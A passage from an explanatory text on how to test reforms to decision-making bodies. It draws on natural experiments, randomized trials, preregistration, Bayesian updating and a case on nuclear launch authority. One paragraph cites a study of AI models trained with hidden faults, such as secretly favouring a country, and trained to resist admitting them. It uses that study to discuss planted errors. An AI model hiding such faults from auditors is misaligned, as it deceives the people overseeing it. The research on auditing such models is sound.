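In the last example, the good procedure seemed to help only because leaders used it mostly in easy crises. If they had chosen the procedure by coin flip, each procedure would have been used in about 25 easy and 25 hard crises, and about 60% of the crises would have ended well under either one. Bodies that decide often are also easier to study, because luck evens out over hundreds of decisions and researchers can observe the same person under both arrangements.

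Natural experiments vary in strength. When a court draws new judges for every case, the process comes close to random assignment. A single rule change is weaker evidence, because anything else that changed at the same time could have caused the difference in decisions.

### Women on appeal panels

The US federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges assigned by rotation. *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared the votes of men on all-male panels with those of men who sat with at least one woman, across 13 areas of law and in cases up to 2002.

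In cases about sex discrimination at work, male judges were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to support the person alleging discrimination if a woman was on the panel. For a male judge with average political views, that was a relative increase of almost 85%. Female judges were about 10 points more likely than comparable male judges to support that person. In the other 12 areas of law, which included abortion, sexual harassment and disability, neither a judge's own sex nor the presence of a woman on the panel had a consistent effect.

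Boyd and colleagues think this pattern best fits the explanation that women knew more about discrimination at work and men found that knowledge credible. If women brought a different outlook to everything, they should have voted differently from men in most areas. If they saw themselves as representing women, they should have differed from men on abortion and harassment, but their male colleagues would have had no reason to change their votes. The explanation Boyd and colleagues prefer is encouraging for advocates of diversity, but unlike Reitmann's theory, it depends on knowledge relevant to the case rather than on visible differences in general. Men may also have given way to be agreeable, which the study couldn't fully test because too few panels had two women.

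Chance is unlikely to explain this result, even though testing 13 areas gives a 49% chance of at least one false finding if no effect is real. The estimate was about four times its standard error, and the information theory had predicted an effect in discrimination cases in particular. The results for the 12 areas where no effect was found are less conclusive. The environmental cases included only 147 votes by men, so the estimate there is uncertain by at least 16 points either way. For disability cases, with 1,648 votes, the margin is about five points.

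The main threat is that the rotation does not assign judges truly at random. Courts in different regions also differ in their politics, so a liberal court might have both more women and more votes for people alleging discrimination. Boyd and colleagues therefore matched votes from mixed panels with votes from all-male panels that were similar in characteristics such as the judge's ideology and the year. Matching removed apparent effects in disability and death penalty cases but barely changed the result for sex discrimination, although unmeasured differences could still bias that result.

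The study shows that one member can change how colleagues vote. But it measured which side the judges supported, and nobody knows which side should have won.

### Queens and war

In hereditary monarchies, the sex of a ruler's children partly determined who ruled next. Dube and Harish (2020), in *Queens*, used this to study whether European states from the fifteenth to the twentieth century were more peaceful under women. They relied on two facts about the previous monarchs that affected the chance of a queen: whether their first child was a boy, and whether they had a sister. A direct comparison of queens with kings could have misled them, because a country might have been more willing to accept a queen in quiet times.

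One study found that states led by queens went to war more than states led by kings. An earlier version covered 193 reigns in 18 states and estimated that queens were 27% more likely to take part in wars between states. Only about 35 of the reigns (18%) were by queens, so a few long wars could greatly affect the estimate.

The method scales up a small difference in how often states are at war. Suppose a queen follows in 30% of cases when the first child is a girl and 10% when it is a boy, and the states are at war in 34% of years when it is a girl and 30% when it is a boy. A first-born girl then adds 20 points to the chance of a queen and four points to the chance of war. If she affects war only by making a queen more likely, having a queen must add 20 points to the chance of war (4 ÷ 0.2).

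The main threat to the estimate is that this condition fails. A king without a son may leave a disputed succession, and rivals may attack whoever inherits. If such disputes accounted for two of the four extra points, the true effect of having a queen would be only 10 points (2 ÷ 0.2). Dividing by 0.2 multiplies any error by five, just as it does the effect. Large families are also more likely to include a sister, and family size could affect war through marriages and alliances.

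Other states attacked single queens more often than single kings, while married queens started attacks more often than married kings. Dube and Harish suggest that queens shared more of the work of ruling with their husbands than kings did with their wives, which left the state better able to fight. If so, changing the ruler also changed how the state was governed and how rivals behaved. As with the hawkish advisers, more war does not necessarily mean worse decisions.

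### When the central bank's transcripts became public

Staff of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The committee soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with new ones. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

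Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using the 19 people who were members at the time. In the discussion of what policy to adopt, the average member afterwards:

- made 16% fewer statements
- asked 29% fewer questions
- spoke 30% more words
- used 45% more numbers

Members seem to have replaced some of their conversation with prepared speeches. But the economy also changed over those eight years, and staff began lightly editing the transcripts, which may have removed some short remarks.

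Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer and more experienced members in the same meetings. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, could not explain a difference between them. Newer members should react more strongly to publication because they have less of a reputation and more to gain from impressing outsiders.

Newer members did react more strongly. When describing the economy, they used more numbers and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests they prepared more. When discussing policy, they asked fewer questions, kept to a narrower range of topics and became less likely to speak like someone who disagreed with Greenspan. The number of questions they asked fell by more than it did for colleagues with 20 more years at the central bank, and the difference was 52% of the earlier average.

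Hansen and colleagues tested which effect was stronger by measuring how closely other members' later remarks matched the topics each member had raised. By this measure, newer members gained influence, including over Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity, though they do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved. The measure is also indirect, since newer members may just have become better at guessing what the committee would discuss next.

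As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Nearly all the effects were statistically insignificant. However, newer members' extra use of numbers in describing the economy was about as large as after the real change, though too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The evidence for better preparation is therefore somewhat weaker than the main results suggest. The study also covers only one committee and one change.

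A reformer can choose to publish only part of a body's deliberations. The Bank of England decided in 2015 to publish transcripts of the second day of its policy meetings, when members read prepared statements, but not of the first day's open debate. Hansen and colleagues think this could keep most of the benefit of publishing and avoid much of the harm.

### Drug panels that stopped voting in turn

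The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on difficult decisions about drugs and medical devices. Before 2007, members generally voted aloud one after another, giving their reasons. The FDA then told panels to vote simultaneously and reveal votes and reasons only afterwards, because it feared that later voters were copying earlier ones.

When members copy earlier votes, a panel can look far more certain than it should. Suppose 11 members each privately reach the right answer 60% of the time, independently. They vote in turn, and once one side leads by two votes, everyone else follows it. The first two votes agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which makes the result 11–0. That result reflects only two people's judgement and is right 69% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.52). If all 11 voted at once, the majority would be right 75% of the time, but the vote would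 hardly ever be unanimous.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares panels before and after the change, using transcripts of 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions on which panels were unanimous fell from about 45% to 26%. In the discussions before the vote, members covered more topics, directed more of their questions to one another and shared the speaking time more equally. One explanation is that members who will not hear each other's votes have to find out each other's views beforehand.

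Adjusting for how varied the discussion was cut the direct link between the voting method and unanimity by more than half, and the link was no longer distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the new rule worked mainly by improving discussion. But a difficult drug could cause both a more varied discussion and a split vote, so this evidence is weaker than the comparison of panels before and after 2007.

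In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord put more weight on copying. They used the same change in procedure to estimate that about half of the panellists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. The share of votes actually copied could be far lower than half, since earlier votes often agree with what a member already thinks. Both explanations could be partly right.

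The most important result is that, after the change, a smaller share of the drugs that panels recommended were later withdrawn or given a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label. Panels also recommended a slightly larger share of drugs, so greater caution does not easily explain the improvement. The rate of later withdrawals and warnings is closer to a measure of decision quality than anything in the studies of judges, queens and central bankers.

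It still has two weaknesses. First, older drugs have had more time to be withdrawn or given a warning. If every drug has a 2% chance of either each year, 26% will have had one after 15 years but only 10% after five, so the comparison is fair only if it follows each drug for the same length of time. Second, it cannot show that the panel was wrong to reject a drug if that drug never reaches the market.

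The main threat to all these comparisons is that other things changed around 2007. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, place the reform in the context of controversies over members' ties to drug companies. If the FDA also became stricter about whom it appointed, composition and process changed together. In 2007, Congress also gave the FDA new powers over drugs already on sale, which could have affected how often it issued warnings.

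Panels also did not all switch at the same time. Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* reported in December 2007 that some panels had apparently not yet adopted the new method, and at least one device panel had sometimes voted simultaneously years earlier. This makes the comparison less clear, but researchers could compare panels that had switched with panels that had not during the same months. That would remove the effect of anything that changed for all of them at once.

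Results from that device panel complicate the idea that later members follow earlier ones. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined the panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005 and found that members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. Simultaneous voting therefore does not remove every effect of speaking order. However, the study left out meetings with unanimous votes, where copying would have been most complete.

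Losing unanimity may also make a panel less influential. BioWorld reported on a study of 376 panel votes from 2008 to 2015, in which the FDA followed the panel's advice 78% of the time, and more often when more members agreed. Giving more weight to agreement is reasonable if members judge independently, but under the old system some of the agreement may have come from members copying each other.

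### Two panels and the H5N1 papers

The next comparison is closer to catastrophic risk, but neither the members nor the rules were randomly assigned. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each submitted a paper describing how an engineered influenza virus could spread through the air between ferrets. Both viruses carried a key protein from H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. The papers might have helped scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature, but they might also have helped someone make one.

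The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended leaving out the details that would allow others to repeat the experiments. Two months later, participants at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board then met again.

| | US board, late 2011 | WHO meeting, February 2012 | US board, March 2012 |
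|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts in fields such as microbiology, public health, security and law | 22 people, including the two lead researchers, journal representatives, funders, influenza laboratory directors and people from countries that had supplied viruses | Largely the same as in 2011 |
| Mandate | Advise the US government on research that could be misused | Deal with the most urgent questions for global public health | Reconsider its advice |
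| Information | The original papers | The papers, explanations from the researchers and new data | Revised papers, explanations from the researchers and confidential briefings |
| Result | Unanimous against full publication | Consensus for full publication, with no published count of votes | 18–0 for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper and 12–6 for Fouchier's |

The board and the WHO meeting differed in mandate, information and how they reached their conclusions, as well as in membership, so membership alone may not explain their disagreement. Membership may have contributed, since people who study influenza might value openness more than security experts do, and the two lead researchers had an obvious interest in publishing. But the WHO group concluded that nobody could quickly set up a system for giving the missing details only to those who needed them, so someone who preferred such a system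 in principle could still have supported full publication.

The board's change of mind is more informative. With largely the same members, it went from unanimous opposition to unanimous support on Kawaoka's paper in about four months. Something other than membership can therefore produce a change as large as the difference between the two bodies. Possible causes include the new information, the revisions, pressure from the WHO's conclusion, and the US government's new policy on such research, which it issued that same week. Michael Osterholm, a board member who opposed publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that officials had designed the March agenda to produce the result they wanted.

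The board's composition may still have mattered. Six members remained opposed to Fouchier's paper after hearing the same evidence as the other twelve, and a board with more people like them might have rejected it. The record cannot show how large this effect was. To find out, a researcher would have to give comparable panels the same papers, mandate and voting rule.

The H5N1 case also does not show which body was right. The journals published both papers in 2012, and the years since then without a known disaster are only weak evidence that publishing was the right decision, as with any quiet period.

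### Would the result hold for another body?

A researcher who wants to apply one of these results to a different body should compare the two on five features.

| | Appeal judges | Central bankers | Drug advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The parties' rights and the law in later cases | The national economy | Patients' health |
| Feedback | Little, unless a higher court reviews the case | Inflation and unemployment, after a long delay | Safety problems years later, but only for drugs on sale |
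| Time pressure | Usually weeks or months | Scheduled meetings of one or two days | Usually a day's meeting |
| Secrecy | Private discussion, published reasons | Private discussion, transcripts after five years | Public discussion and votes |
| Selection of members | The president and the Senate | The president and the Senate for some, regional banks for others | The FDA, from outside experts |

Counting similarities is not enough. What matters is whether a difference would interrupt the mechanism behind the original result, and each feature can do this in its own way:

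- *Stakes.* People may prepare more for a decision that could kill millions, but they may also be more afraid of being the only one to object. The effect of a reform could therefore grow or shrink, and no study of ordinary decisions can tell which.
- *Feedback.* Members can learn whose judgement to trust only if they find out who was right. A body that rarely finds out may ignore a well-informed newcomer or trust a confident one too much.
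- *Time pressure.* If simultaneous voting helps mainly by improving discussion, a body needs hours of discussion to get most of the benefit.
- *Secrecy.* The central bankers changed because outsiders would eventually read their words. Members who expect their records to stay secret for life have much less reason to change.
- *Selection of members.* The women on appeal panels influenced their colleagues in the one area where they probably had extra knowledge. A selection process that admits only people with the same experience could remove that advantage.

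A panel reviewing dangerous experiments would resemble an FDA drug panel in that outside experts would study technical evidence, meet for a day and advise an agency. It would probably have less feedback and more secrecy, but neither difference would stop members from copying earlier votes or asking one another more questions. The FDA evidence is therefore a fairly good reason to try simultaneous voting on such a panel.

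The size of the benefit is less certain. In the example with 11 members, simultaneous voting improved accuracy by about six points, but that gain would fall to about three if half of the cases depended on one unchecked laboratory report that every member had read. If the agency's director made the decision after hearing opinions in turn, a rule about votes would have no effect unless the director also collected those opinions separately.

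Evidence from high-stakes decisions is of little use for understanding a nuclear crisis if the mechanism behind the result is absent there. Monarchs deciding on war faced stakes closer to those of a nuclear crisis than judges or drug advisers face. But if married queens fought more because their husbands took over part of the government, we can infer little from that about a woman who becomes president and appoints her own Secretary of Defense.

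## Designing a new test and saying what would refute the claim

A government or company can test whether a reform would improve its panels by assigning people or procedures at random, without waiting for a natural experiment. Scientific conferences, journals and software companies have already done this with real decisions. According to *The present and future of peer review*, a review of research on how journals choose papers, such experiments are the most rigorous kind of test and also the most demanding. Consent is hard to obtain, the bodies that agree may be unusual, and people may behave differently when they know they are in a study.

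### Two panels with the same file

One design gives the same file to two panels that don't know about each other. The organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference whose committees choose which papers to accept, have done this twice. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe how they ran the second experiment in 2021:

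1. They picked 10% of the submitted papers at random and assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each.
2. They made a copy of each paper, split its reviewers at random between the two versions, and put different senior people in charge of each.
3. They did not tell the reviewers about the experiment, and they barred anyone who joined one panel late from joining the other.
4. They accepted a paper if either panel recommended it, unless someone had found a "fatal flaw".

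The two panels disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35%. But 118 of the 882 papers were counted as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Among the other 764, the panels disagreed on 27%.

The panels were even less consistent about ethical concerns. One set of panels flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If committees on dangerous research are similar, whether anyone raises a concern may depend largely on who reads the file.

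To test a reform, a researcher would change the membership or procedure of one panel in some pairs and leave both panels unchanged in others, to measure how often ordinary panels disagree. The direction of the disagreements also matters. Suppose an ordinary and a reformed panel disagree about 23 files, and the reformed panel is stricter in 17 of them. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven less than 4% of the time, so the reform has probably made panels more cautious.

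This design cannot show which panel was right. Two panels that rely on the same misleading report may agree and both be wrong. The researcher also has to decide what happens to a real file when the panels disagree. The NeurIPS rule let in 92 papers that the conference would otherwise have rejected, which did little harm. For dangerous experiments, a safer rule would be to go ahead only if both panels approve.

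### Random procedures for successive decisions

A body that makes many decisions can choose the procedure for each one at random. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) used this design at ICML, another large machine learning conference, to test whether the first person to speak sways everyone else. The researchers selected 1,544 papers on which the reviewers had given different scores. For about half of the papers, chosen at random, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the online discussion. For the rest, they asked the most critical one. They later asked the reviewer at the other extreme to join in, so that the two groups of discussions would differ in who spoke first but not in who took part.

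The conference accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference of −4 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to +1). If people followed the first speaker, the first group should have done better. However, all the reviewers had submitted written reviews before the discussion, and people who haven't written anything down beforehand may be easier to sway.

In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) varied membership as well as procedure. Over 18 months they studied 88 inspections of new software at Lucent Technologies, a telephone equipment company. They randomly assigned each inspection one, two or four reviewers and one or two sessions, and drew the reviewers at random from a pool of 11 developers. None of these choices significantly affected how many defects the reviewers found, though some combinations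 took much longer.

The developers worried that a bad arrangement would delay a real product. Porter and colleagues therefore agreed in advance to drop any arrangement once they had enough evidence that it was ineffective, and they did drop several. Any body that experiments with important decisions should have a similar rule. But researchers learn less about the arrangements that end early. For example, only seven inspections had a single reviewer and a single session.

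The design can fail in other ways:

- *People carry habits over.* Members who have learned to write down their judgements first may keep doing so when the lot tells them not to. The two procedures then become more alike, and the difference between them shrinks.
- *Someone manipulates the order.* If the chair knows which procedure comes next, he or she can hold back a difficult file. The researcher should draw the lot only after the file arrives.
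- *Decisions are not independent.* At ICML, many reviewers discussed several papers. Stelmakh and colleagues repeated their analysis with 937 papers chosen to reduce this overlap and reached the same conclusion.
- *Nobody knows the right answer.* Porter and colleagues could count the defects that reviewers found but not the ones they missed. They tried to estimate the total from how often two reviewers found the same defect, but reviewers often found completely different ones.

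### Staggered adoption across bodies

If a reform will eventually apply to every body, the researcher can randomise the order in which they adopt it. Medical researchers call this a *stepped-wedge trial*. All the bodies start with the old procedure, and one or more switch to the new procedure at regular intervals until all have switched. The *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* says that ideally no body knows its date in advance, though in practice many want time to prepare.

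The order should be random because otherwise the keenest or best-run bodies may go first. Hargreaves, Prost and colleagues (2015), in *How important is randomisation in a stepped wedge trial?*, discuss a hospital study whose planners chose not to randomise for ethical and practical reasons. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* argues that nobody should withhold a reform they already know works just to measure its effect. But if the reform has to arrive gradually anyway, a stepped wedge trial is a valid option and gives better evidence than most studies without random assignment.

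Its main weakness is that, on average, researchers observe the new procedure later than the old one, as *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples* points out. Suppose four committees adopt a reform at the start of years 2, 3, 4 and 5. Over five years, the ten committee-years without the reform fall in year 2 on average, and the ten with it fall in year 4. If better software raises the share of errors that every committee finds by 3 percentage points a year, a reform with no effect will appear to raise it by 6 points.

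The researcher can avoid this mistake by comparing committees within the same year. Yet Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes, in *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Stepped Wedge Trial Design* (2016), cited a review in which 67% of published stepped wedge trials did not adjust for changes over time.

Other mistakes in the analysis can matter just as much. The Chicago police randomly assigned officers dates for training in treating the public fairly, and the first analysis found large effects on complaints and the use of force. According to *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021), that analysis did not account for the different sizes of the groups trained each month. After a correction, the effect on complaints was no longer significant and the effect on the use of force was borderline. The confidence intervals for both included effects near zero and effects large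 enough to matter, so the corrected study could neither support nor refute the claim that the training works.

The change in FDA voting would have been much easier to interpret if the agency had staggered it across panels and drawn lots to decide which switched first. Staggered adoption works less well when bodies share members, because those members may bring the new procedure to a body that is not yet due to adopt it.

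### Planted errors in files under review

The designs above need a measure of who was right, and planting errors provides one. Researchers seldom do this. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reviewed 22 randomised trials at medical journals, only two of which used manuscripts with added errors.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors that the researchers had planted. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training made little difference.

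A government could run a similar test on panels that review risky experiments, to find out whether writing down judgements before the discussion helps them catch mistakes:

1. Specialists write realistic proposals and plant one serious error in each, such as a wrong estimate of how easily a virus spreads.
2. Other specialists try to find the errors. The researcher replaces any that nearly everyone or nearly no one finds, since those could not reveal a difference.
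3. The researcher assigns panels at random to the old or the new procedure and mixes the planted files with sound ones, to see whether panels become suspicious of everything.
4. Someone who does not know which procedure a panel used judges whether it found the error.
5. An official outside the panels keeps a list of the planted files and makes sure that nobody acts on an approval.

Suppose panels find the error in 50% of files under the old procedure, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 70%. The formula for counting catastrophes also works here, with files in place of body-years:

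- variance under the old procedure: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- variance under the new procedure: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- files in each arm: 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.21) ÷ 0.20² = about 90

This assumes that every file is independent, as if a different panel reviewed each one. If each panel reviews ten files, a good panel will find many of the errors and a poor one few. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation. At a correlation of 0.1, a panel that finds half of the errors on average has a 55% chance of finding the second error once it has found the first. The researcher has to multiply the number of files by:

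1 + (files per panel − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9

The test now needs 90 × 1.9 ≈ 170 files in each arm, which means 17 panels. Recruiting one or two more would be sensible, because the formula slightly underestimates the number needed when there are so few panels. Giving each panel more files reduces the number of panels needed only up to a point. With 20 files each, the test would still need about 13 panels in each arm, and even with unlimited files it would need nine.

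The main danger is that planted errors may differ from real ones. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 AI models to have hidden faults, such as secretly favouring one country, and had an AI investigator look for them. The best tool they tested raised the investigator's success rate from 36% to 58%. Most of the gain came from models that had learned the fault from documents describing it. The tool helped less with models trained on examples of the faulty behaviour, and little when those models were also given the stronger of two kinds of training against admitting the fault. A researcher who planted faults in only one way could therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate a tool. A test of a reform to a human panel could go wrong in the same way, so the planted errors should vary in kind and in how well the specialists hide them.

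A test should also change one thing at a time. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers with a checklist tool spotted poor reporting more accurately than journals' usual procedures. Both the people and the procedure differed, so we can't tell which of them helped. To find out, researchers would also have to test junior reviewers without the tool and the usual reviewers with it.

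### Deciding in advance what would refute the claim

A test can count against a claim only if the researcher has said beforehand which results would do so. Researchers usually do this through *preregistration*, which means submitting a dated plan before collecting the data. If the plan is secret, an outside auditor could keep a sealed copy. The plan should specify the main measure, the analysis, the number of files, the reasons for excluding any, and the *smallest effect of interest*, which is the smallest improvement that would justify the reform.

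That last number depends on the resources the reform requires. Suppose a five-person committee reviews 200 files a year, ten of which contain a serious error, and the new procedure takes each member an extra hour per file. An improvement of ten percentage points would catch one more error a year and take 1,000 more hours. If the members think catching that error is worth 1,000 hours but not many more, their threshold is ten points.

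The researcher then compares the threshold with the 95% interval for the effect.

| Change in errors found, in percentage points | What follows if the threshold is ten |
|---|---|
| −4 to +6 | The test refutes a useful benefit |
| −15 to +25 | The test decides nothing |
| +2 to +18 | The reform helps, but perhaps too little |
| +12 to +24 | The reform is worth adopting |

The first result rules out any improvement of ten points or more, while the second is compatible with both a large benefit and serious harm. Careless readers may describe both as "no effect" because neither is statistically significant. Statisticians use *equivalence tests* to show that an effect is too small to matter in either direction, which requires the whole interval to lie between −10 and +10. To refute the claim of a useful benefit, only the upper end has to be below +10.

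A statistically significant effect can also be too small to justify acting on. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* describes a trial with 418 reviewers, in which trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine planted errors and untrained ones found 2.7. The difference was 0.55 errors (interval 0.20 to 0.90), or about 6 percentage points as a share of the nine errors (interval 2 to 10). Training probably helped, but a journal that required an improvement of at least ten points would have little reason to pay for it.

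The test with 170 files in each arm is too small to refute a ten-point benefit. If panels found half of the errors under both procedures, the interval would run from about −15 to +15. To have an 80% chance of getting the upper end below ten when the reform does nothing, the researcher would need:

- if the files were independent: 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 0.10² = 392 files in each arm
- with ten files per panel: 392 × 1.9 = about 745 files, or 75 panels, in each arm

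A test with about 19 panels in each arm should give a clear answer about a claimed benefit of 20 points. Refuting a claimed benefit of only 10 points would take about four times as many panels.

Both sides should also write down what they expect to happen, because people can easily believe afterwards that they expected the result. Before the first NeurIPS experiment in 2014, its organisers predicted how often the two panels would disagree. According to *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the panels disagreed about 43 of 166 papers, roughly in line with the predictions.

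### How far a null result should change a belief

A *null result* is one that does not show the predicted effect. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how likely it was if the claim is true, compared with how likely it was if a rival explanation is true.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that a reform works. If it does, the study has a 20% chance of a null result, because even a good study can miss a real effect. If it doesn't, the chance is 70%. It is not closer to 100% because a flaw in the study, such as a marker who guesses which panels are new, could make a useless reform look good. Then:

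- the claim is true and the result is null: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- the claim is false and the result is null: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28
- probability that the claim is true after a null result: 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.28) = 30%

A positive result would have raised the probability from 60% to 80% (0.48 ÷ 0.60). People who plan to become more confident after a positive result must therefore be willing to become less confident after a negative one.

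Someone who started at 90% confidence would reasonably still be 72% confident after the null result. A second, independent null result of the same kind should lower that to about 42%.

A weak study should change beliefs much less. If a small study would miss a real effect 70% of the time, and would give a null result 95% of the time when there is no effect, then a null result lowers a 60% belief that the effect exists to only about 53%. Advocates who call a study too weak to refute their claim may therefore be right, provided they would have said so before seeing the result.

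### Evidence within a single case

When a body makes too few decisions for any of these experiments, a researcher can still examine one decision closely and ask what evidence each explanation predicts. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished a *hoop test*, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, from a *smoking-gun test*, which nearly proves a claim that passes it.

Suppose somebody claims that an appointed devil's advocate led a committee to refuse an experiment. Checking whether the committee heard the advocate's objection before it decided is a hoop test, because the claim is false if it didn't. A smoking gun would be a draft approval from before the meeting, followed by a refusal that repeats an objection only the devil's advocate had raised. The table uses invented probabilities to show how each piece of evidence might change a 60% belief in the claim.

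| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance of finding it if the claim is false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee heard the objection before deciding | 95% | 50% | 74% | 13% |
| A draft approval, then a refusal repeating the objection | 30% | 2% | 96% | 52% |

Passing the hoop test supports the claim only mildly, because committees hear many objections that they ignore. Failing the smoking-gun test weakens it only slightly, since most committees don't keep such complete records. For secret bodies, even a failed hoop test may be weak evidence against the claim if the relevant minutes are missing.

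Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs must also pass a hoop test. It claims that members kept their doubts to themselves, so some of them must have had doubts. Schlesinger's private memos show that at least one did. The memos are not a smoking gun, because Kennedy might have approved the invasion even if Schlesinger had spoken up.

The researcher should choose these tests before reading the archive, since someone who already believes the claim can see almost any document as conclusive evidence for it. Even conclusive evidence would show only that the devil's advocate changed the decision, not that the change was an improvement.

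### Excuses after a null result

Advocates can nearly always find a reason to discount a disappointing study. Some of these reasons are good, and researchers can specify in advance, in the study plan, when each would be valid.

| Excuse | When it is fair | When it is not |
|---|---|---|
| "It was not real diversity" | The members did not differ in the way that the theory requires | The panels fitted the definition in the plan |
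| "It was badly implemented" | Records show that panels did not follow the procedure | The panels followed it, or ordinary panels could never be expected to |
| "It was too soon" | The study ended before the period stated in the claim | The advocate had agreed to the period |
| "It was the wrong measure" | Nearly all panels found every error, or nearly all found none | The measure worked, but the advocate now prefers another |
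| "The study was too small" | The interval includes the smallest effect of interest | The whole interval lies below it |
| "Real panels are different" | A specific difference would interrupt the mechanism | The advocate would have accepted a positive result from the same panels |

Whether a theory's supporters can dismiss a study because its panels lacked diversity depends on the theory. If the panels had equal numbers of men and women but the members thought alike, Cremer and Kemp could reasonably object, but a supporter of Reitmann's theory could not. A researcher can determine whether the objection applies by measuring how much the members' private judgements differ before they meet.

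Poor implementation is the hardest excuse to judge, because reforms are rarely carried out perfectly. To account for it, Stelmakh and colleagues checked who had opened the discussions. The most favourable reviewer did so for 53% of papers in the group where the researchers had requested this and 9% in the other group, so the request changed the opening speaker for only about 44% of papers. If the request affected acceptance in no other way, the effect of changing the speaker is the overall difference in acceptance divided by 0.44, or about −9 points, with an interval from −18 to +2. The evidence against a large advantage for the first speaker's side still holds after this correction.

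Someone deciding whether to adopt a reform may care more about the effect of asking committees to follow a procedure than about the effect of following it. If half of all committees ignore the instruction even with training and reminders, a government that issues it will get the effect of asking, which is smaller. An advocate could still propose a stricter version that committees cannot ignore.

But an advocate who makes a claim stricter or adds a condition after seeing the result is making a new claim. It may be true, but the old data cannot confirm it, because the advocate changed the claim to fit them. For example, after a null result, an advocate might notice that mixed panels did better when they had an experienced chair. The next study should assign experienced chairs at random and name a result that would make the advocate give up the new claim too.

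## Worked example on who must consent to a nuclear launch

Some reformers want to change a single decision rule so that an American president would need someone else's agreement before using nuclear weapons. The idea dates back to at least 1972, when Senator William Fulbright tried to ban the use of nuclear weapons without a declaration of war (Whitlark, 2019). The proposals differ in who would have to agree, and to what, so an argument for one may not support another.

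### Deciding on a launch and carrying it out

Knight-Boyle traces the president's sole authority to a 1948 National Security Council paper, which left the decision to the "Chief Executive". The Department of Defense reaffirmed the policy in a 2024 report to Congress.

Many people help to carry out a launch order, but they check only that it is authorised. A code card proves that the caller is the president. The command centre converts the order into a coded message, and the crews compare its codes with those in their own safes. On a submarine, four officers reportedly have to take part in a launch. These rules stop an officer from launching without an order. Like the missile crews' votes, they do not check the president's judgement, because a crew in an underground bunker cannot know why the president gave the order.

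Only the senior officers at the command centre and at Strategic Command are likely to know enough to recognise an illegal order and refuse it. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, is more pessimistic and thinks a president could definitely launch an attack without good cause, especially by choosing an existing option against an acknowledged adversary.

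The system's designers worried more about generals than about presidents. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* lists keeping the decision out of military hands as one virtue of the present arrangement. Blair said in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* that Cold War planners assumed the president would be sane.

Officials have twice tried to add a check informally. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to consult him or the Secretary of State before obeying a nuclear order from President Nixon, though Just Security's *Repairing and Strengthening Norms of Nuclear Restraint* (2022) notes that such accounts are second-hand. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers to call him if President Trump gave a nuclear order. Officers would not have been obliged to follow either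 instruction. Milley later told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Governments publish little about their launch rules, and the written rules may not describe what would happen in a crisis. In Britain the prime minister alone can authorise nuclear use, and in France the president can. A 2022 North Korean law gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also calls for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system.

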